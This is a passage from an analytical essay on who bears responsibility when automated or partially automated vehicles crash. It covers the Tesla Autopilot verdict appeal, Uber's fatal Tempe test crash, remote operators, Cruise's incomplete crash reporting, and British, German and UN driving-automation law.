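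Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, with the appeal pending, several of Tesla's supporters filed arguments, including the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The three asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

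Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not convincing by itself, since two parties can both be reckless and still contribute unequally to a crash. For punitive damages, Florida requires proof of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which in car design cases means a disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Judge Bloom held that a jury could find this because Tesla had received warnings about where drivers used Autopilot and could have restricted it.

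Tesla's better argument rests on *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another Autopilot crash. A Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in that case in February 2025 because Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards. Judge Bloom considered the Benavides case different, though the court hearing Tesla's appeal may disagree. She cited the plaintiffs' evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have corrected them, and that other carmakers had avoided them.

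The parties also disagree about how to apply Florida's limit on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. Judge Bloom applied it to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. The Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's share should count, which would permit up to $127.7 million. It also argues that the US Constitution may limit punitive damages to an amount equal to that share. The table shows what Tesla would pay under each outcome, and what the hypothetical $300 safeguard would save a maker if every crash led to that outcome.

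| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla pays | As a share of the $129 million loss | Saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $242.6 million | 188% | $940 |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million | 132% | $660 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.1 million | 66% | $330 |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | 33% | $165 |
| Tesla wins outright | Nothing | 0% | Nothing |

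The maker would fit the safeguard under the first three outcomes, but under the third only if it expected nearly every crash to end in such a judgment. If the judgment stands, it would need to expect this in only about one crash in three. The real proportion is probably much lower, since few crashes reach a jury. A large punitive award can therefore look excessive in a single case while the company still pays less than the total harm from all its crashes.

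The Chamber of Commerce replies that such awards are a tax on innovation. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla might have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance altogether. Such awards can discourage makers from offering features that prevent crashes. Suppose a feature prevents ten crashes for every one it contributes to. The drivers would have been liable for the ten, so preventing them saves the maker nothing, but the maker may have to pay for the one. Unless customers pay extra for the feature, the maker could lose money by offering it.

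This argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. The Chamber of Commerce points out that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions, and Ford gave a similar reason for limiting its own system. A stricter lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings doesn't have this drawback, and attentive drivers could keep using Autopilot as before.

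### Settlements and defence wins

Tesla has won other cases. In 2023, the jury in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot found that Tesla was not to blame. The driver in that crash had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case with a victim outside the car. Jurors may find it easier to rule against a carmaker when the person suing did nothing wrong.

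Many cases never reach a jury. Electrek reported at least four more settlements in the months after the Benavides verdict, with dozens of similar cases still in the courts. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* describes a settlement from September 2026, less than two months before trial. The case arose from a crash in February 2023, when Genesis Mendoza Martinez's Model S hit a fire truck that was blocking a California motorway with its lights flashing. The crash killed him and seriously injured his brother. Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and the car's data reportedly showed that he had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. Judge Vince Chhabria had let the family's misrepresentation claims proceed and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". Misrepresentation claims are easier for a driver's family than for a bystander, because the driver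 may have believed what the company said.

A trial in the Mendoza case could have tested how jurors treat a driver who was apparently holding the wheel but did not react. That behaviour is closer to the ordinary lapses on Volvo's test track than McGee's was. The case instead ended in a settlement that gives the family money on undisclosed terms.

Settlements generally compensate people without much accountability, since the company does not have to explain itself in public. A trial can force it to, though not easily. In the Benavides case, according to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher then recovered the data, and the judge penalised Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

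Jury verdicts do not show how often partial automation is at fault in crashes, because companies have reason to settle the cases they expect to lose and go to trial in the ones they expect to win.

### Careless drivers and insured companies

If makers pay more, drivers might take less care. Economists call this moral hazard, which Di and colleagues define as an incentive to behave recklessly without bearing the full risk or cost. The worry is reasonable in the simple model, where the maker's and driver's shares add up to 100 per cent. Raising the maker's share from 33 to 60 per cent reduces the driver's from 67 to 40, which weakens the driver's financial reason to be careful.

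In practice the effect may be modest. Drivers also risk death, injury, prosecution and the loss of their licence, and a carmaker cannot remove those risks by paying compensation. McGee had 23 strikeouts while legally responsible for the car, so the threat of liability evidently did little to make him attentive. However, most experiments on inattention have not varied who would pay for a crash, so they cannot measure the effect.

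Courts can also avoid some of the trade-off by basing payment on fault instead of fixed percentages. Suppose a maker has to pay the whole loss if it omitted a safeguard worth more than its cost, and nothing if it fitted the safeguard. It would spend the $300. The remaining losses would fall on the driver, who would have a full financial incentive to take care. But it is difficult for a court to work out what the safeguard would have cost and how many crashes it would have prevented. The experts in Miami could not agree on even one crash. Punitive damages can also increase the maker's burden without reducing the driver's.

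Insurance can also separate what each side pays from how it behaves. If an insurer charges every carmaker the same premium, a maker gains nothing by fitting the safeguard. If the premium reflects expected claims, the incentive returns, but it is no larger than it was without insurance. For a maker with a 33 per cent share, the safeguard reduces the insurer's expected payments by $165, so the insurer has no reason to discount the premium by more than that. Insurance therefore cannot make up for a liability rule that puts too little of the loss on the maker.

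Insurance probably reduces drivers' motivation less than it seems to, because very large awards would not motivate them much anyway. McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, far more than most motorists could ever pay. Someone with $50,000 in savings has the same amount to lose from a $1 million award as from an $86 million one. A higher premium after each claim may influence that person more, because they can expect to pay it.

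Insurers can easily check whether a car has a driver-monitoring camera, and an app can record phone use, but neither detects a wandering mind. Premiums are therefore likely to reward good equipment and discourage obvious distraction, while doing little about lapses that drivers cannot control.

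## Inside the company: staffing, remote operators and safety culture

An employer can do more about lapses than an insurer can, because it decides how long the person watching a vehicle works, whether a colleague sits alongside and whether anyone reviews the camera footage. The best-documented example is Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Most of the facts come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

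### The crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 44 miles an hour. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or action |
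|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second |
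| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Herzberg was crossing the road throughout, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and so had no record of movement from which to predict her path. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet the company used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers for such crossings, and drivers said they often saw pedestrians do this on the road.

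Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the car slowed gradually and left any further action to the safety driver.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on, which suggests that it could have resolved the conflict earlier.

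### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She grabbed the wheel too late to make any difference. During the trip, she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. Streaming records show that a television show was playing on her personal phone for the whole trip.

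Her lawyers said she was glancing at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. If that is true, she was still not watching the road, but she was looking away to do another part of her job. No trial tested this account. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicts this.

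NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Herzberg would have come into the driver's normal view as the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before the impact. NTSB calculated that the driver would then have had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully. That figure seems slightly too low, because NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time available, but a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at constant speed. Stopping would have taken about 70 feet, which leaves 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to react.

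That is almost exactly the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review of 129 studies. Uber's safety drivers were supposed to keep their hands and a foot hovering over the controls, so they should have been faster than average. An attentive driver could probably have stopped, but without much time to spare.

### How Uber ran the tests

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), former employees describe how the person at the wheel called out cyclists and traffic signs while a colleague checked on a laptop whether the software had detected them. Uber then installed a tablet that made it easier to record problems, and gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies. But managers were pressing for distance.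 Employees recall an instruction to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week.

NTSB found that the change removed a second observer and a reminder to stay attentive. The remaining person now had to use the tablet as well, which meant looking away from the road.

Every car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors, or about 16 drivers per supervisor. Each supervisor could have reviewed ten minutes of video per driver every week in less than three hours. Ten minutes from a trip like Vasquez's last one would probably have revealed the problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed her recordings, so it is unknown whether she had behaved this way before. One supervisor told Wired that the company did not want drivers to feel spied on.

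Uber knew that some of its drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers doing so, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The real number was probably higher, because Uber usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation.

Robbie Miller, an operations manager, had also warned executives about safety in an email days before the crash (Fortune, 2018). He recommended putting a second person back in each car and running a much smaller fleet. He also wrote that cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting damage that happened while people were driving manually, but his staffing recommendation did not depend on the exact number of crashes.

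It was unclear who should have acted on such a warning. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. NTSB described the division's safety culture as inadequate. It used the term to mean the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation manages risk, which procedures and regular checks should support. For example, Uber had rules against phones and drugs but did little to enforce them. Vasquez never took a drug test for the company, even after the crash, although its policy required one.

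### Probation for the driver and no charge for the company

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also found that Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement.

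Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that this conclusion contradicts NTSB's own analysis, which emphasised how badly people supervise automation. The objection has some merit. NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company that creates the conditions for a typical effect is a strong candidate for its main cause. But complacency does not force an operator to start a television show. NTSB also does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes does not show who was most culpable.

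Only the driver, Vasquez, was convicted of a crime. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", according to LAist. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

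Vasquez met most of the preconditions for blame. The brakes and steering worked. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. She had received a bonus for her performance, which leaves little reason to doubt her general motivation. Her self-control is doubtful, as it is for anyone who has to watch a reliable machine. But she had been on the road for only 39 minutes, and leaving a phone in a bag is much easier than stopping one's mind from wandering. Some blame therefore seems fair, though less if she was reading work messages.

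Uber's managers had more power than Vasquez and much more time to use it. They could have restored the second person, reviewed the recordings or kept the cars off the road. They knew that drivers were using phones. Their motivation was more doubtful, since the company wanted test miles. As a group they met the conditions at least as well as she did, but this is harder to say of any one manager. Miller recognised the danger but evidently could not change the staffing himself, while the head of operations was responsible for safety but lacked the expertise. This is the problem of many hands, and it may be why no manager faced charges. Polk gave no reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law.

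Elish suggested in MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) that regulators should consider whether the role companies give safety drivers is reasonable. Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the crash by watching the road. But the crash had several causes, and prosecutors charged only her, although she had no say in how many people sat in the car.

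### Separating honest error from recklessness

Adam Caplinger, an Uber safety driver in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car, and reported himself. The video showed he had kept typing after the car moved off, which he did not remember. Managers dismissed him, saying they had to set an example, according to Wired. Colleagues could reasonably have concluded it was safer to say nothing. Uber would then have lost evidence that drivers were reaching for their phones as soon as they worked alone.

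Aviation has an approach to this problem called "just culture", which the psychologist James Reason helped to popularise in the 1990s. Employees can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the employer still disciplines recklessness and deliberate harm. A common version distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

- **Honest error**, such as misreading a display. The employer supports the person and looks for a flaw in the task.
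- **Risky habits** whose danger the person no longer notices, such as glancing at messages on a quiet road. The employer coaches the person and removes whatever encourages the habit.
- **Recklessness**, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. The employer disciplines the person.

Reason also recommended a "substitution test", which means considering whether a colleague with similar training might have done the same in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably achieve little. Caplinger's typing looks like a risky habit, since other safety drivers did similar things. Streaming a show for a whole trip looks worse. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had dismissed for taking a photograph at work, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct went well beyond his own lapse. A just culture would therefore probably not have protected her if she was watching the show. But it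 might have brought Uber more reports from people like Caplinger, and so given it an earlier reason to put the second person back.

Someone has to decide what counts as reckless, and managers who set mileage targets have an interest in blaming the employee instead of the targets. A panel from outside the operations department would be more credible, and it should apply the same test to managers. An employer also cannot promise that prosecutors will accept its decision, so employees may still hesitate to report an incident that injured someone.

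### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had corrected many of these faults. The NTSB reports that each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift to four and required a break after two. A new safety department, separate from the teams developing and testing the software, took over training and operational safety. Any employee could report a concern and ask the company to suspend testing.

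Miller in effect asked for a suspension, but the cars kept running. A rule stronger than a right to ask would name a person who can stop the fleet without permission from anyone responsible for mileage, and who must answer each suspension request in writing by a deadline. If that person kept the cars running after a warning like Miller's, investigators would know whom to question.

Supervisors' work also needs checking. A camera that reports every long glance away from the road achieves little if nobody reads the reports, and a supervisor who receives too many may dismiss them all. The safety department could regularly check a sample of supervisors' decisions. Rewards also affect safety, because a driver who earns a bonus for miles loses money by stopping when tired. In February 2018, Uber sensibly told supervisors that tired drivers could go home without punishment, but that memo was its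 only communication about fatigue.

### Making a monitoring job doable

Rest breaks and cameras limit the harm a dull job can cause, but they don't make the job more engaging. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) examined what would make oversight work more engaging. They ran workshops with four groups of three people from computer science and psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, then discussed what they needed and designed a better interface on paper.

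Many overseers tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches that used their judgement, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

Faas and colleagues connect these needs to a model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. The table applies the model to Uber's two ways of staffing a car.

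| Characteristic | Two people in the car | One person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Calling out what is on the road | Watching the same route in silence |
| Mastery | A colleague confirms at once what the software detected | Most feedback comes at debriefs |
| Agency | The driver can take over at any time | The same |
| Relatedness | Constant contact with a colleague | None during the drive |
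| Tolerable demands | One person watches and the other records | One person does both |

Uber's original routine therefore met many of the model's recommendations, perhaps by accident. The comparison also shows why a takeover button is not enough, because agency was the only characteristic that did not change.

The workshops are only indirect evidence about vehicles, because someone grading tests can put down the paper and think, whereas a safety driver has a few seconds. The participants also described what they wanted, but the workshops did not test whether it would help them catch more errors. A company could find out by measuring how quickly drivers who call out hazards notice a staged failure on a test track, compared with drivers who watch silently.

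### Remote operators

Driverless vehicles have nobody on board to supervise them, so companies give part of that work to remote staff, who seem mostly to offer advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time. They work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle.

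Signal delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. If the camera picture reaches a remote driver a quarter of a second late and the command takes as long to return, a vehicle moving at 30 miles an hour travels nearly 7 metres in that half second, plus however far it goes while the driver reacts. The same delay hardly matters to an adviser whose vehicle is waiting at the kerb. Distance accounts for only a small part of the delay, since a signal in optical fibre covers 12,000 kilometres in about 0.06 seconds. Processing the video and sending it over a busy mobile network can take longer.

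The number of vehicles per person matters for both kinds of work. Suppose each vehicle needs help 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one adviser covers 20 vehicles. About 12 per cent of the time, two or more vehicles will need help at once and at least one will have to wait. If ten advisers instead share requests from 200 vehicles, more than ten vehicles will need help at once only about 4 per cent of the time.

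This calculation fails when one event affects many vehicles. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo said that a surge of requests for confirmation had caused delays and added to congestion. A company that plans staffing from average demand will have too few people when demand surges. It would be unfair to blame an adviser who answered hastily in such a surge, unless the adviser ignored a safe option such as leaving the vehicle stopped.

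Outsiders know little about how companies manage these jobs. In February 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) began an inquiry into seven American companies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that their replies showed large differences in operators' qualifications, response times and use of overseas staff. Markey wants federal oversight, so he has reason to emphasise the problems, but the evidence comes from the companies' own answers. The differences suggest that the companies follow no common standard.

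An ordinary driving licence shows that someone can drive a car they are sitting in, but it is weak evidence that they can judge a junction through cameras. An adviser in the Philippines also needs to know American traffic rules. Companies could test for both directly with recorded scenes. Location may matter even more after a crash, because an American court or investigator would find it harder to question a worker abroad. The company should therefore be ready to explain what the worker saw and why they answered as they did.

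Remote operators also have limited knowledge. They typically join a situation partway through, and they see what the cameras show but may not hear or feel what a person on board would. The software's request can direct their attention to the wrong thing. If the request is about whether a lane is clear, an adviser may answer correctly and never look at the pavement, where a child is about to step out. Whether it is fair to blame the adviser depends on what was on the screen and how long the adviser had to look at it.

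### Cruise's account of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

A human driver might not have avoided the first impact either, but the dragging was much harder to excuse. Cruise's early public statements described the other driver and the taxi's braking but left out the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, Cruise staff tried to play the full video but did not say what it showed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that internet problems had interrupted the video in some meetings. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown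 it the dragging, and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators. However, in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report, which omitted the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

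Cruise played the video without explaining it, leaving officials to find the few seconds that the company knew mattered. Even if every meeting had gone smoothly, this would not have been accountability in Bovens's sense, because officials cannot ask good questions about an event they don't know happened.

The taxi had no safety driver to blame, and ten leaders at Cruise lost their jobs, largely because of how the company had handled the aftermath. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed the other nine the following month.

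Cruise could have avoided much of this by making one senior person responsible for telling regulators the worst known facts first. That person should not also manage publicity, because a press office has reason to emphasise the hit-and-run driver. Employees who notice an omission need a way to correct it without their manager's approval. Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials, and any of them could have described it briefly.

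## How the law divides responsibility between driver, company and operator

Cruise could choose who spoke to regulators and how much that person told them. Legislation can restrict such choices, and it can also settle what the person in the driver's seat has to do and who pays after a crash. To judge whether a law does this fairly, one has to know who must act while the system is driving and whether the law ensures that this person is able to do so.

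A hypothetical crash makes it easier to compare countries' laws. A car with conditional automation is travelling at 70 miles an hour, the British motorway limit, while its user reads an article on the built-in screen. The car detects a stopped van and issues a takeover request. Five seconds and 156 metres later, before the user has touched the controls, the car hits the van and injures the van's driver. The average participant in takeover experiments would have acted by then, but some ordinary people would not have.

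### The company behind a British self-driving car

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects users only in vehicles that pass a "self-driving test". A feature passes if it can drive safely and legally while nobody controls the vehicle or monitors the road in order to intervene immediately. Partial automation relies on that monitoring, so it cannot pass, and the Act does not protect a driver who supervises it. The transport secretary applies the test with the help of a statement of safety principles, which must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

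The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the feature may drive, and whether it needs a person in charge on board. Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The government checks in advance that the entity is of good repute, financially sound and competent. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that the entity needs money for software updates over the vehicle's life and for any penalties.

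If a company's authorised vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the transport secretary can fine the company, order it to correct the fault or compensate other road users, or suspend the authorisation. One infraction is enough for suspension. The company does not face a charge of careless driving when its car drives badly.

The Act reserves prison sentences mainly for people who mislead the regulator about safety. Giving false safety information, or failing to provide information when required, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that later killed or seriously injured someone. Regulations can require a company to nominate a person to be responsible for its information. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominee is also guilty unless they took all reasonable precautions.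 Senior managers are guilty too if they consented to the offence or connived in it.

This is close to what Cruise lacked, but the Act does not require the nominee to be senior or to have access to engineers' test reports. The nominee must agree to the role, but a company could still choose a compliance officer who sees only what other departments send. The defence of reasonable precautions should protect that officer in court, but the regulations could prevent the problem by requiring companies to give nominees the power to obtain the information they need.

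### The user-in-charge and the end of immunity

A person who switches on a feature that needs someone on board stops being the driver and becomes the "user-in-charge". According to the Department for Transport, this person must have a licence, be sober and awake, stay in the driver's seat and be able to take over within the time allowed, but does not have to watch the road. They may use the car's own screen, which switches off when the car issues a takeover request, but using a mobile phone remains illegal. Takeover experiments partly support that distinction, since holding a device delayed people more than looking at something hands-free.

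Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. This immunity covers dangerous driving, for example, but not drunkenness or the lack of a licence. It also does not cover setting off in a car whose dangerous condition would have been obvious to a competent and careful user. If the car hands back control when a collision is already unavoidable, the user is still immune, provided that they then drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances.

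The immunity does not apply in four situations:

- The car has issued a proper takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", and the time allowed for taking over has run out.
- The user has chosen to leave the vehicle where it is illegally parked or stopped.
- The vehicle has used a road or entered an area without anyone paying the toll or charge.
- The user, or someone else with the user's knowledge, has tampered with the vehicle so that the feature runs where the authorisation does not allow it.

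Under the Act, the transport secretary must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that every lawful user, including users with disabilities, can perceive the request to take over. The time allowed for this must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must drive safely and legally throughout. When that time runs out, the car must give another alert and deal safely with a user who has not responded. If it fails to do so and this causes the offence, the user remains immune.

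If the user sleeps through the request and the car continues at full speed into a queue of traffic, the user has failed to stay awake but would probably not be guilty of dangerous driving, because the car should have coped without a response. If the car instead stopped as safely as it could and another vehicle ran into it, the user would have no immunity, but the Act would not treat the car's behaviour as the user's own. A court would therefore have to consider what the user did or failed to do. A user who had suffered a stroke could presumably raise the same defence as any driver who lost consciousness.

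These protections depend on how long users have to take over, but the Act sets no minimum time. The Department for Transport asked the public whether there should be one, whether users need special training and how often they should be tested. Until the government decides, the Act provides only an assurance that users will be able to do what it requires.

### Vehicles with nobody in charge

A driverless vehicle has a licensed operator instead of a user-in-charge. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Using a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

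One company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity. Where they are separate, the Act roughly divides responsibility between them. Suppose an operator breaks its licence conditions by sending out a taxi with a dirty camera, and the taxi runs a red light. If the operator's breach was the only cause, the transport secretary cannot order the self-driving entity to take corrective action over the red light. This exemption does not apply if the software should also have detected the dirty camera. The rule should discourage each company from blaming the other for a fault they share.

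The Department for Transport sensibly proposes that advice from an operator's remote staff should not be safety critical, and that the driving system should retain final responsibility for how it drives. The vehicle should therefore not drive into a solid object even if an adviser mistakes it for an empty bag. The department also asked how many vehicles one adviser should support and what limits there should be on advisers' hours. An operator may contract this work out but keeps the legal responsibility. The government can require a company to take all reasonable steps to make a worker available for questioning, even if the worker has no other connection to Britain. The interview can take place online, which makes it easier to hold an adviser in another country to account, although the worker may still refuse to be questioned.

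### What carmakers may call their systems

The Act also restricts advertising. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that, from 7 January 2027, companies may use terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" in marketing to British users only for vehicles that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves. They may still use "autonomous emergency braking" to describe a single feature if they do not imply that the whole car drives itself.

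"Autopilot" is not one of the protected terms, although the IIHS survey found that the name misled many drivers. It may still fall under a separate offence, which covers any communication by a company that is likely to mislead users into thinking an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A court would have to decide whether a name alone could mislead users in this way.

Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, but it does not ensure that drivers stay attentive.

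### What was in force in late 2026

British motorists could not yet rely on the immunity, because it applies only in authorised vehicles. Full implementation of the Act, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until September 2026. At the end of July it had not responded to the evidence it had collected on takeover requests and operator licensing, though GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework* reported plans for another consultation before the end of the year. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* calls the Act "light on detail" and says that a clear allocation of liability will need several sets of regulations.

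The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes an older scheme that lets the government list vehicles that can drive themselves. Listing a vehicle changes who pays after a crash but does not give the user immunity from prosecution.

Rules on permits for driverless taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. The government grants the permits but needs Transport for London (TfL) to consent to services in the capital. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that TfL should have full power over permits in London. The committee was also unconvinced that operators' safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets. TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether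 to consent, but had not given a date. If TfL consented without adequate evidence and a taxi then injured someone, TfL would have to answer for its consent, which it could have refused, even though ministers issued the permit.

### Germany's driver who may look away

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed drivers to turn away from the road and the controls while an automated system is driving, provided they remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must resume control without undue delay when the system prompts them, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist. The car must give the prompt with enough time to spare, but the statute does not specify in seconds how much time that is or how quickly the driver must respond.

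In German law, the person who switches on the system remains the driver. They have no immunity like that of the British user-in-charge, so a court would decide whether they were negligent. The statute permits drivers to look away, so reading is not in itself negligent. The duty to notice obvious circumstances puts the driver at greater legal risk. Suppose snow begins to fall and a system designed only for dry roads carries on without a warning. A British user-in-charge would still be immune. A German driver might have to explain why they did not look up, and a court would have to decide how obvious the snow was to a driver who was allowed to be reading.

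The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate the victim regardless of fault. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this. The keeper's liability for death and injury is capped at €10 million, twice the usual limit, if an automated system was in use.

In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres. An implementing regulation requires supervisors to have technical qualifications. The vehicle must detect when it cannot continue, propose a manoeuvre and provide the information needed to judge it. It must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must stop safely by itself if necessary. Of the laws compared here, this one fits the human role most closely to what a person can do, because the supervisor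 makes occasional decisions and does not have to watch continuously. However, the statute does not limit the number of vehicles per supervisor, and someone with too many would have little time to consider each proposal.

### United Nations rules on assistance and takeovers

Many countries base their technical standards for vehicles on United Nations regulations, which determine whether a car can go on sale but leave blame and compensation to national law. UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, including partial automation. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, these systems "only assist the driver but never replace the driver", so the driver remains responsible for controlling the vehicle. The regulation is clear that the driver must act, but the experiments on supervision give reason to doubt that drivers always can.

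UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads and drive instead of the user. According to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive information service, such a system must manage all situations, including failures, and must be able to stop the car if the user does not respond to a takeover request. It must also suspend whatever the user is watching on the car's screens. The Department for Transport reports that the user must have at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a safe stop, and calls this period a de facto international benchmark.

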